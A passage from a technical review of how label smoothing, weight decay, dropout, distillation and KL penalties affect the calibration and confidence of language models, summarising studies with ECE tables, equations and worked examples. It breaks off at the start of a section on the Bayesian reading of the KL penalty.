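| Alpaca | LLaMA3-8B | 0.638 | 0.636 | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| Alpaca | Gemma2-2B | 0.528 | 0.532 | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tulu3Mixture | Mistral-7B | 0.600 | 0.603 | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Tulu3Mixture | LLaMA3-8B | 0.651 | 0.646 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
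| Tulu3Mixture | Gemma2-2B | 0.533 | 0.531 | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral-7B | 0.602 | 0.602 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| OpenHermes | LLaMA3-8B | 0.654 | 0.646 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma2-2B | 0.541 | 0.542 | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Calibration error fell in all nine comparisons, and accuracy never dropped by more than 0.008. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the improvements were smaller but consistent. For example, label smoothing lowered the expected calibration error of LLaMA3-8B tuned on Tulu3 from 0.058 to 0.035.

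These results seem to conflict with the Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which SFT did much less harm than preference training. Both can be true, because cross-entropy favors calibration only on the kind of data a model trains on. Huang and colleagues trained on conversations and tested on exam questions, which they treat as outside the training distribution. They cite a theorem that gives a tighter bound on calibration error outside that distribution when a model's internal features are less redundant. Fine-tuning tends to make features more alike, and Huang and colleagues argue that smoothing keeps them more varied. The theorem makes strong assumptions about how the features are distributed, so this explanation is tentative.

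The experiment tests smoothing's effect on calibration fairly cleanly, but it doesn't measure discrimination or compare smoothing with temperature scaling, which might have achieved much of the same gain.

*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* extended the work to translated versions of MMLU, using three similar models on MMLU-ProX in 29 languages and GlobalMMLU in 42. On GlobalMMLU, the Gemma2-2B base model had an ECE of 0.051. Tuning on OpenHermes raised this to 0.317 without smoothing but lowered it to 0.044 with smoothing. Accuracy was almost the same either way (0.372 and 0.370). Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.023 before tuning on Tulu3, 0.073 after tuning without smoothing and 0.038 after tuning with smoothing.

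In Yoruba, which the tuning data did not include, ordinary tuning made the model more confident but no more accurate. Smoothing reduced this excess confidence even though it acted only on the tuning data. A correction that doesn't single out particular questions can work here because the model has become too confident in general.

The gains were smaller on MMLU-ProX, where questions have up to ten options. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE after OpenHermes tuning was 0.159 without smoothing and 0.153 with it. Mistral-7B was an exception to the general pattern, since ordinary tuning improved its ECE on this benchmark from 0.150 to about 0.13. Smoothing improved it further, to about 0.11.

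### Small models with large vocabularies

When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same data, label smoothing clearly helped the largest model, but the benefit shrank as the models got smaller. They explain this with a lower bound on entropy.

A language model computes its logits by multiplying a vector of $D$ numbers, its hidden state, by a matrix with one column per token. If no entry of the hidden state exceeds $\sigma_h$ in size and the matrix can stretch a vector by at most a factor $\sigma_C$, then the length of the logit vector is at most $\rho\sqrt{D}$, where $\rho = \sigma_C\sigma_h$. Under that limit, the most confident distribution has one high logit and all the others equally low. The gap between them is

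$$g = \rho\sqrt{\frac{D\,|V|}{|V|-1}} \approx \rho\sqrt{D}$$

where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. The top token's probability is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + (|V|-1)\,e^{-g}}$$

and the entropy can't fall below the entropy of that distribution. Suppose that the largest possible gap is 12. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the model can be at most 84% confident in a token. With 256,000 tokens, the limit is 39%. Doubling $D$ while keeping $\rho$ fixed raises the gap to 17 and the limit for the larger vocabulary to 99%. Huang and colleagues conclude that a small model with a large vocabulary has trouble becoming overconfident, which leaves smoothing little to correct. Smoothing can't cure underconfidence, because it only ever pulls toward the uniform distribution.

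The theorem doesn't rule out overconfidence on a multiple-choice test that rescales the options' probabilities to sum to one. The bound limits the probability of one token among the whole vocabulary, but a logit difference of 12 between the letter A and each of the letters B, C and D would still give A more than 99.99% of the probability that the four share. The theorem also doesn't show that real models operate near the bound.

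Gemma2-2B is also an awkward case. It is small, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and showed both the worst overconfidence and the largest gains in the table above. Huang and colleagues attribute this to softcapping, which limits logits to a fixed range and, they say, lowers the minimum entropy. But softcapping should, if anything, raise it. The trend across the LLaMA3 sizes is useful, but its cause is uncertain.

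### Better calibration, worse error detection

Label smoothing can make a model better calibrated while making its confidence a worse guide to its mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right with or without label smoothing. Without smoothing, it gives 50 answers at 99% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 50 at 90%, of which 22 are right. Its ECE is 0.245 and its AUROC is 0.81. With smoothing, it gives 50 answers at 75% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 at 65%, of which 30 are right. Smoothing improves the ECE to 0.05 but worsens the AUROC to 0.62. Someone who checked only the less confident half of the answers would miss two errors without smoothing and ten with it.

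*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of loss in image models. In selective classification, a system accepts a prediction if the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise rejects it or passes it to a person. *Coverage* is the share of predictions the system accepts, and *risk* is the error rate among them. Only the order of the confidence values matters, because the threshold can be adjusted.

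They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and a third model to label the pixels of street scenes. Only the smoothing rate changed between runs. On ImageNet, smoothing slightly reduced errors when the system accepted every prediction, but increased them when it accepted only the most confident ones, and higher smoothing rates did more damage. When at most 1% of the accepted ImageNet predictions could be wrong, the system could accept almost none of the smoothed models' predictions.

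The loss was greater on unfamiliar data. Xia and colleagues mixed the ImageNet test photographs with sketches of the same classes and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions, about 9,100 images. A ResNet-50 classifier trained without smoothing made 168 errors on these images, compared with 470 at a smoothing rate of 0.1 and 905 at 0.3. Most of the additional errors were on sketches. Smoothing had therefore raised the classifier's confidence in wrong predictions relative to correct ones.

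They trace the cause to the gradient of the loss. Let $\hat y$ be the model's top answer, $z_{\max}$ its logit and $p_{\hat y}$ the true probability that it is right. Smoothing changes the gradient on that logit by

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LS}}}{\partial z_{\max}} - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}}{\partial z_{\max}} = b\left(p_{\hat y} - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Training moves the logit in the opposite direction, so a positive value pushes it down. Suppose two predictions both have 90% confidence, but the true probability is 0.95 for the first and 0.30 for the second. With $b = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the extra downward push is 0.095 on the first and 0.030 on the second, so label smoothing reduces confidence more where that confidence is justified.

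This problem doesn't occur at the optimum given earlier. The function $(1-b)p + b/K$ rises with $p$, so a model at the optimum ranks its answers exactly as an unsmoothed model would. Any two of its predictions with the same confidence also have the same chance of being right, so the unequal push can't arise. Real models fit some inputs much better than others, and the ranking suffers where predictions with equal confidence have different chances of being wrong.

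The gradient analysis applies to training examples, so we need evidence that it also holds for new ones. Xia and colleagues compared test predictions that had the same softmax confidence. In the smoothed models, the top logit was higher for wrong predictions than for right ones, as the analysis predicts, while in the unsmoothed models it was about the same for both.

This difference also suggests a fix that requires no retraining. *Logit normalization* subtracts the average logit, divides the logits by their $p$-norm, and uses the largest result as the confidence score:

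$$s = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\left(\sum_k |z_k|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

Here $p$ is the whole number from 1 to 8 that works best on held-out data. Suppose the three leading logits out of 1,000 are 12, 9 and 9 for one image and 14, 11 and 11 for another, with the rest near zero. The softmax gives the top classes almost the same probability, 0.90 and 0.91. With $p = 2$, the normalized scores are 0.69 and 0.67, so the image with the higher top logit now ranks lower. In smoothed models, the prediction for that image is more likely to be wrong. Normalization recovered most of the lost performance in smoothed models and did little for unsmoothed ones. The score only ranks predictions, so turning it into a probability requires separate calibration.

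How far this applies to large language models is uncertain. The only text experiment by Xia and colleagues used a small recurrent network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, with a high smoothing rate of 0.6. Smoothing again lowered the overall error rate and worsened the selective results. The argument depends only on the loss, so it should hold for any architecture. Language models also often face questions unlike their fine-tuning data, and the image models did worst on inputs unlike their training data. However, the effect may be weaker in large pretrained models, which may fit many questions well. It was weaker on simple tabular data, which Xia and colleagues attribute to a better fit. The two studies of smoothed instruction tuning do not settle this, since neither reports AUROC or errors at different levels of coverage.

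### Smoothing only what the model already knows

If uniform smoothing is too imprecise, developers could apply it selectively. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, looked for the training examples that cause overconfidence. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question many times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They called a training example *known* if the model's most likely answer was right every time, and *unknown* if the model was never right, even with some randomness in sampling.

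They then fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, using six mixtures that ranged from entirely unknown to entirely known examples. Calibration worsened as the share of known examples rose. When the model trained only on known examples, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. With unknown examples, accuracy and confidence rose together. On questions from other sources, the model trained on unknown examples was also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.77.

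This fits the earlier account of overconfidence, since a model can only lower its loss further on examples it already knows by becoming more certain. Deleting a quarter of those examples improved calibration on one dataset but worsened it on another. Fine-tuning on new facts instead also carries a risk, since Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that it can encourage hallucination.

Their method, CogCalib, keeps all the data but applies a calibration term such as label smoothing only to known examples. An example counts as known if the model's loss on it is below a threshold, which CogCalib updates as the model learns. On OpenBookQA, Llama3-8B's ECE was 0.112 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.025 with selective smoothing. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the corresponding figures were 0.165 and 0.048. Accuracy did not fall on any of the five multiple-choice datasets.

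Selective smoothing also did better than smoothing every example, which reduced accuracy. A separate test suggests this is because the model still needs the full training signal for material it has yet to learn. Applying the calibration terms to unknown medical questions consistently lowered the model's accuracy on other tasks, while applying them to known questions made little difference.

The comparison with temperature scaling is less convincing. Temperature scaling reduced calibration error (ECE) on OpenBookQA only from 0.112 to 0.099, a much weaker result than Guo and colleagues obtained with image classifiers. When the model was trained on open-ended questions and then tested on OpenBookQA, temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.127 to 0.407. A better way of fitting the temperature might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

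Wang and colleagues also tried Pereyra and colleagues' confidence penalty on known examples. The penalty gave the best calibration in several tests on unfamiliar subjects but was sensitive to its coefficient. On ARC-Challenge, the ECE was 0.072 at a coefficient of 0.1 and about 0.16 at both 0.075 and 0.125.

The findings on image models suggest that selective smoothing could have a drawback. It lowers confidence on examples the model already gets right, and by Xia and colleagues' analysis, this kind of pressure makes right answers harder to tell from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues report accuracy and ECE for CogCalib but not AUROC, so their results do not show whether CogCalib had this effect while improving calibration.

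### Learning uncertainty from a teacher

Another approach is to replace the uniform distribution with one that depends on the question. In *knowledge distillation*, a model (the student) learns to match the probabilities of another, usually larger model (the teacher). If the teacher's probabilities $t_k$ take the place of the uniform ones in the smoothed target, the optimum becomes

$$q_k = (1-b)\,p_k + b\,t_k$$

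After "The student did well in", uniform smoothing adds the same probability to "maths" and "giraffe". A teacher model can give "maths" a substantial probability and "giraffe" almost none. Like any reference model, the teacher causes no distortion if it matches the data, but otherwise it pulls the student model toward its own mistakes.

*Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation* (2020) described distillation as an adaptive version of label smoothing and predicted similar gains in calibration. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023) tested the comparison on four text classification tasks and found that label smoothing always lowered the model's confidence, while distillation raised it in most settings. The student took on the teacher's level of confidence along with its knowledge, so the choice of teacher determined how sure the student became.

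*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) found that label smoothing improved a network's own calibration but made it a much less effective teacher for distillation, so smoothing the teacher doesn't combine the benefits of the two methods. Smoothing drew the network's internal representations of each class into tight clusters, which erased information about how examples of one class resemble those of another. Losing this information didn't hurt the network's own accuracy or calibration, but a student needs it to learn which wrong answers are nearly right.

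Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, tested whether a teacher's probabilities reduce hallucination in language models. They trained three students, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the instruction dataset Dolly, with a larger model from the same family as each teacher. The loss added a distillation term to ordinary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{supervised}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}}$$

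They tried weights $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 10 and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning. They then had the students summarize news articles and used automatic measures to check whether the articles supported the summaries. On XSUM, a set of BBC articles, the score from a factual consistency classifier rose from 73.8% to 76.2% for Llama-2, from 79.2% to 80.9% for Llama-3.1 and from 76.0% to 77.6% for Qwen. These figures use the best weight for each student, and the gains are only slightly larger than the spread between runs with different learning rates and batch sizes.

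A second measure, which uses the model's attention to the article to detect unsupported text, gave mixed results. On XSUM it improved from 71.6% to 73.6% for Qwen but fell from 91.2% to 89.7% for Llama-2. The Llama-2 student also trained on answers its teacher wrote, so that comparison changed the data as well as the labels.

The experiment therefore offers modest support for distillation, but it can't show that a teacher's uncertainty works better than uniform uncertainty, because the main comparison has no model with ordinary label smoothing. A fair test would train students on the same text with hard labels, uniform smoothing and teacher probabilities, and match the last two for average entropy. The outcome is hard to predict because a teacher puts the extra probability on plausible alternatives, which better indicate what the answer might be but also lead to more believable errors. With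 uniform smoothing, most of it goes to tokens that make no sense, which readers would notice.

Nguyen and colleagues measured only whether summaries stayed faithful to a supplied article, so their results do not cover false statements about the world. They also warn that a student model may inherit its teacher's hallucinations. Their three teachers were all instruction-tuned models, which Nakkiran and colleagues often found to be overconfident, so they can pass on unwarranted certainty as well as useful doubt.

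## Do weight decay and dropout change how sure a model is?

Unlike label smoothing, weight decay and dropout don't change the training targets, so they can affect a model's confidence only indirectly. Weight decay most likely does this by changing the size of the logits.

### Weight decay and the scale of the logits

Suppose a model gives four options the logits 2, 0, 0 and 0. The softmax turns these into a probability of 0.71 for the first option. Multiplying all four logits by 1.5 raises that probability to 0.87, and multiplying them by 0.5 lowers it to 0.48.

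A network's last layer produces the logits by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix of weights. Halving every entry of that matrix halves every logit, which has the same effect as a temperature of 2. Weight decay pulls these weights toward zero, so it should lower confidence. Cross-entropy loss has the opposite effect on examples the model already gets right, because the loss keeps falling as the logits grow. The final size of the logits depends on the balance between these two effects.

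Guo and colleagues tested this in 2017 by training a 110-layer image classifier with different amounts of weight decay. Calibration improved as they added decay, well past the setting that gave the best accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose slightly at the strongest settings, perhaps because so much decay interfered with the optimization.

They also followed a similar network through training on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the cross-entropy on those images rose because the network's probabilities were getting worse. Fine-tuned language models can behave similarly. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions and found that the validation loss rose after a couple of passes over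 the data. Accuracy hardly dropped with further passes, but ECE increased.

However, weight decay is an unreliable way to control the size of the logits. Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, used temperature scaling to find how large an image classifier's logits should be on average, but found no decay rate that produced logits of that size. At rates up to 0.001, ten times the usual value, the logits stayed far too large. At 0.003 and above, the decay outweighed the gradient and shrank all the weights to zero.

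Penalizing the logits directly worked better. On CIFAR-100, a penalty on their squared size cut the average size of a ResNet-50's logits from 43.8 to 10.6 and its ECE from 13.95% to 5.52%. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 75.8%.

Normalization layers, which most modern networks contain, may be part of the reason weight decay has so little effect on a model's confidence. Such a layer rescales its input to a standard size, so shrinking the weights just before it leaves its output essentially unchanged. Shrinking the last layer's weights can still change the model's confidence, because nothing rescales the logits before the softmax.

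Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, trace the effect to that layer in graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. At each training step with learning rate $\eta$ and final-layer decay $\lambda$, the decay multiplies the old weights by $1-\eta\lambda$. This divides their contribution to the logits by a temperature

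$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\eta\lambda}$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, $\tau$ is only 1.001, but after 1,000 steps without any gradient the combined temperature would be 2.7. In real training the gradient opposes the decay, and Huang, Xu and colleagues also derive where the two balance. At that balance, the final-layer weights equal $1/\lambda$ times a sum of hidden states, each weighted by the model's remaining error on that training example. If $\lambda$ is large, the weights can be large only if large errors remain, so the model is less sure of the right answers.

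Graph networks are usually underconfident, so the remedy was to reduce weight decay. On Cora, a dataset of research papers linked by citations, adjusting the decay in only the final layer calibrated the model far better than adjusting it in every layer, which also lowered accuracy. The theorem about a single step should also apply to other networks that end in a softmax, but the experiment covers only graph networks.

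The corresponding part of a language model is the matrix that turns the hidden state into one logit per token. In the earlier example with 32,000 tokens, the entropy bound of Huang, Lu and Zeng implies that shrinking this matrix's weights by a tenth would lower the highest possible confidence in a token from 84% to about 60%.

### Could a temperature do the same job?

If weight decay only rescales the logits, it is redundant for calibration, because temperature scaling can do the same thing. But a regularizer may also change how the logits differ between examples, which a single temperature cannot undo.

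Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, found that regularized networks can be harder to recalibrate. They tested three regularizers, including label smoothing and a penalty on the absolute size of the logits. They did not test weight decay, which targets logit size less directly than that penalty does. They trained networks on three image datasets and on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts sorted by topic. The table gives ECE in percent, before and after temperature scaling.

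| Dataset | Ordinary training, before | Label smoothing, before | Logit penalty, before | Ordinary training, after | Label smoothing, after | Logit penalty, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3.03 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 0.72 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.43 | 2.72 | 2.93 | 0.95 | 2.54 | 2.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.53 | 2.27 | 8.07 | 1.35 | 1.37 | 3.92 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 20.82 | 5.85 | 13.31 | 3.11 | 5.22 | 2.71 |

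Ordinary training gave the worst calibration on every dataset before temperature scaling. After scaling, it gave the best calibration on all three image datasets, although label smoothing practically tied with it on CIFAR-100, and the logit penalty gave the best calibration on the one text dataset.

To explain the reversal, Wang, Feng and Zhang sorted the training images by difficulty, counting an image as hard if the network learned to classify it reliably only late in training. In ordinary networks, the top logits covered a wide range and tended to differ between easy and hard images. The regularizers squeezed the logits into a narrow range, with much the same values for easy and hard images. A temperature can widen that range again but cannot restore the lost differences. Xia and colleagues found a related loss in their smoothed classifiers, where right predictions were harder to distinguish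 from wrong ones.

Weight decay may or may not improve a model's confidence estimates beyond what temperature scaling can do. To find out, researchers would have to fit a separate temperature to every model in a sweep, then compare the remaining ECE and the AUROC. Guo and colleagues' sweep shows ECE before any such correction, so temperature scaling alone might have produced much of the improvement.

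### Weight decay in language models

Han and colleagues compared 38 pretrained models in five groups. Within each group, only the weight decay differed. Three groups used the Llama-2 design, with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters. The other two used OLMo-2 models with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained on either 20 or 140 tokens per parameter. Decay ranged from 0 to 10 in the two smaller Llama groups and from 0 to 1 in the others. The researchers then fine-tuned most of the models on twelve tasks covering step-by-step reasoning, commonsense questions and safety.

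They were mainly interested in plasticity, meaning how well a pretrained model learns from further training. In every group, the best results after fine-tuning came from a weight decay above the usual 0.1, sometimes even though the model was worse before fine-tuning. For the OLMo-2 models trained longer, raising the decay from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining validation loss from 2.609 to 2.621, but 0.3 gave the best average reasoning performance after fine-tuning.

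Stronger decay also reduced overfitting in the OLMo-2 models with the shorter training, where the gap between validation loss and training loss shrank steadily as decay rose. This could matter for honesty, because a model that retains less of its training text may learn fewer rare facts. If its confidence in those facts also falls, it may only become more cautious, but otherwise it will produce more false statements with the same assurance.

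Han and colleagues measured accuracy, answer quality as scored by a reward model, and the harmfulness of replies to 100 malicious prompts. They did not measure calibration, hallucination or abstention. However, they sampled sixteen answers to each reasoning question, and the share that agree would roughly measure how sure a model is of its final answer, like the semantic confidence that Nakkiran and colleagues measured. The same design could therefore test calibration with little extra work.

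One study did vary weight decay in a language model and measure calibration, although only in fine-tuning. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, worked with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights $W^*$ frozen and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter:

$$W = W^* + \alpha BA$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices with few entries, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so the model is unchanged at first. Weight decay shrinks $B$, which pulls the model back toward its pretrained state and therefore toward the pretrained model's probabilities, much as a KL penalty does. Weight decay on a whole network instead shrinks the weights, and perhaps the logits too.

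They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B for 20 passes over each of six multiple-choice datasets. The standard decay of 0.01 barely reduced overconfidence, so they applied decays of 100, 500 and 1,000 to $B$. Each step shrinks $B$ by the decay times the learning rate of 0.00005, so a decay of 1,000 removes 5% of $B$, a decay of 100 removes 0.5%, and the standard decay removes 0.00005%.

Such strong decay usually improved calibration and usually lowered accuracy, roughly as one would expect from a pull toward the pretrained model. In their example, the pretrained model, given a few worked examples in its prompt, was well calibrated but often wrong, while the fine-tuned model was more accurate but overconfident. Strong decay partly reverses both changes. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained adapters generally improved both accuracy and calibration, with or without the decay.

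### Dropout in pretraining

Dropout may affect confidence by changing how a network stores information, since the network can't safely rely on a single feature for any answer. It has no obvious link to the size of the logits.

Liu and colleagues tested what this does in pretraining that passes over the text only once. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, and two Pythia models that predict the next token, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The dropout rate was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the model, and some runs used dropout only for the first 35% of training. The models without dropout did best on every measure:

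- They had a lower loss on held-out text.
- The Pythia models were better at preferring grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones on BLiMP, a test of 67 grammatical phenomena.
- After fine-tuning, BERT scored higher on reading comprehension and marginally higher on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Using dropout only early in training also did worse than using none. On the larger Pythia model, a dropout rate of 0.15 did less damage than 0.3 but still slowed learning.

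A higher held-out loss means the probabilities were worse overall, since cross-entropy is a proper loss. It doesn't show whether they were badly calibrated, because a model that has learned less also has a higher loss. The reading test, SQuAD 2.0, includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, and a model should indicate when this is the case. The reported scores cover only the answerable questions, so they don't measure abstention.

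Liu and colleagues suspect that dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact. To test this, they tried to overwrite facts in the BERT models. MEND, which turns a fine-tuning gradient into a targeted change of the weights, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout, as expected if those models store fewer copies of each fact. ReFT, which alters the model's internal representations instead of its weights, showed no significant difference. The hypothesis therefore has some support, but they did not count the copies directly.

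Extra copies could reduce or increase hallucination. They might make a model more robust, so that it gives the same answer however a user phrases the question. They might also be inconsistent with each other, so that one phrasing leads to the right answer and another to a wrong one. Liu and colleagues describe both possibilities and cite earlier work for each, but they did not measure hallucination. A more direct test would be to ask each model the same questions in many wordings and compare the answers.

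### Dropout as a source of uncertainty estimates

Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but *Monte Carlo dropout* keeps it on. The model processes the same question several times, each time with a different random part of the network switched off, and its prediction is the average of the resulting probabilities.

The justification comes from Bayesian statistics. Many settings of a network's weights can fit a limited set of data, and a Bayesian prediction averages over all of them in proportion to how plausible they are. Computing this average exactly is impossible for a large network, but Gal and Ghahramani argued in 2016 that training with dropout approximates it, with each random mask acting as one draw from the plausible networks.

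Weight decay also has a Bayesian interpretation. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for the reward models used in RLHF, treats a penalty on squared weights as a prior belief that the weights are near zero. But training with that penalty finds only the most plausible set of weights. To measure how much uncertainty remains after training, researchers have to separately estimate the spread of plausible weights around that set.

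Monte Carlo dropout keeps some of that spread. Suppose that two masks give Canberra probabilities of 0.95 and 0.25, so that the average is 0.60. On another question, both masks give the top answer 0.60. The averages are equal, but only the first question makes the masks disagree. A standard decomposition of entropy, which *RewardUQ* sets out, separates the two cases:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p^{(k)}) + I$$

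Here $\bar p$ is the average prediction, $p^{(k)}$ is the prediction under mask $k$, and $I$ measures the disagreement. If we count only Canberra against everything else, the total entropy is 0.67 in both cases. Disagreement accounts for 0.29 of it on the first question and none on the second. In principle, disagreement reflects uncertainty that more data could resolve, and the rest reflects randomness in the answers themselves.

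The method requires a model trained with dropout, since otherwise the masks only degrade its predictions. This rules out most direct uses on large models pretrained without dropout, but engineers can add dropout when they fine-tune an adapter. The method also needs several passes for each question. *RewardUQ* reduces the computation by placing dropout just before the output layer, so that only the last step has to be repeated.

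Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph used Monte Carlo dropout on the adapter's input as a baseline, and found that separately trained adapters made a better ensemble. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) give more detailed figures in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, for which they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with several kinds of adapter. The table gives ECE in percent for five of them. The models tested on the two college subjects had been trained on OpenBookQA, so those questions were unfamiliar.

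| Test | Plain adapter | Weight decay | Dropout in training only | Monte Carlo dropout | Learned masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 16.35 | 15.77 | 12.67 | 13.69 | 5.60 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.00 | 6.62 | 9.49 | 6.73 | 2.88 |
| WinoGrande (medium) | 13.83 | 14.26 | 12.99 | 13.05 | 3.25 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.77 | 12.19 | 10.19 | 9.76 | 3.12 |
| BoolQ | 8.69 | 8.40 | 4.42 | 7.95 | 1.82 |
| College chemistry | 32.46 | 34.79 | 30.15 | 30.91 | 14.58 |
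| College physics | 38.41 | 38.50 | 38.27 | 33.08 | 15.46 |

Weight decay did not help overall. It lowered ECE in three of the study's ten tests and raised it in seven, and several of the differences were no larger than the spread between repeated runs. The earlier improvement with LLaMA-13B appeared only at thousands of times the standard decay, so a difference in strength might explain why the two results seem to disagree.

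Dropout used only in training roughly halved the error on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but increased it on ARC-Easy. Monte Carlo dropout lowered ECE in all ten tests, but by less than two percentage points in eight of them. The two columns come from different methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping dropout on.

The last column shows the method that Zhang, Ren and colleagues propose. An adapter's update is a sum of simple components, and their method puts a random switch $z_j$, equal to 0 or 1, on each:

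$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{r} z_j\, b_j a_j$$

Here $b_j$ is a column of $B$ and $a_j$ is a row of $A$. The method learns a separate probability for each switch from the data, whereas ordinary dropout would give every switch the same fixed probability. A KL term keeps the learned probabilities close to a chosen starting value. At inference, the model averages its predictions over ten sets of switches. Accuracy stayed close to that of the plain adapter.

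The learning appears to matter. Switching off a fixed number of randomly chosen components instead, and averaging the predictions in the same way, gave worse results even at the best fixed number, which varied from task to task. With the learned method, however, answering took six to eight times as long as with a plain adapter.

Most of these tests have a fixed list of options, but Zhang, Ren and colleagues also tried open-ended trivia questions. They measured confidence by the agreement among answers from different sets of switches. The ECE was 5.15% and the AUROC was 0.82, close to the results of other Bayesian adapters. They didn't include a plain adapter in that comparison, so we can't tell how much the switches added over ordinary repeated sampling.

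All these adapter studies calculated confidence from the model's probabilities or from repeated answers. None tested whether stronger weight decay or more dropout made a model word its answers more cautiously, invent fewer facts or say "I don't know" more often.

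## What does a KL penalty preserve, and what does it let go?

Unlike weight decay and dropout, a KL penalty acts directly on the model's probabilities, so we can calculate which parts of the reference model's uncertainty should remain after training.

### The optimum and the price of a hedge

For one prompt, the KL-penalized objective given earlier is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

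and its optimum, with the normalizing constant $Z$ written out, is

$$\pi_\star(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Take the logarithm of $\pi_\star$ and substitute it into the KL divergence between any policy $\pi$ and $\pi_\star$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\star) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right] + \ln Z = \ln Z - \frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}$$

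Rearranging gives $J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\star)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only if $\pi$ equals $\pi_\star$. RL with the penalty therefore amounts to matching a fixed target distribution.

Suppose a reference model answers a question with a flat assertion 40% of the time and a hedge 60% of the time, and the reward is 0.5 higher for the assertion. With a KL penalty of coefficient $\beta$, the optimal policy has odds of $(0.4/0.6)\,e^{0.5/\beta}$ of asserting rather than hedging. It gives the flat assertion 52% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 64% at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

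We can also ask how much extra reward it takes to raise the share of assertions from $p_{\text{ref}}$ to $p$:

$$\Delta r = \beta\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

Raising the probability of assertion from 40% to 99% takes a reward advantage of $5\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, assertion would have to earn 5 points more reward than hedging, but at $\beta = 0.001$ it would need only 0.005 more, which a small quirk in a reward model could easily produce. The required advantage is the same whether the reference model hedged because it lacked the answer or out of habit. The penalty protects other habits, such as flattery, in the same way.

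Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Values of $\beta$ from two projects are comparable only if their rewards are on the same scale. GRPO also changes the scale from question to question, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the gap between them after this division is 2 when half the group is right and 3.3 when 90% is right. The same $\beta$ is therefore weaker, relative to the reward, on the easier question.

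### The Bayesian reading

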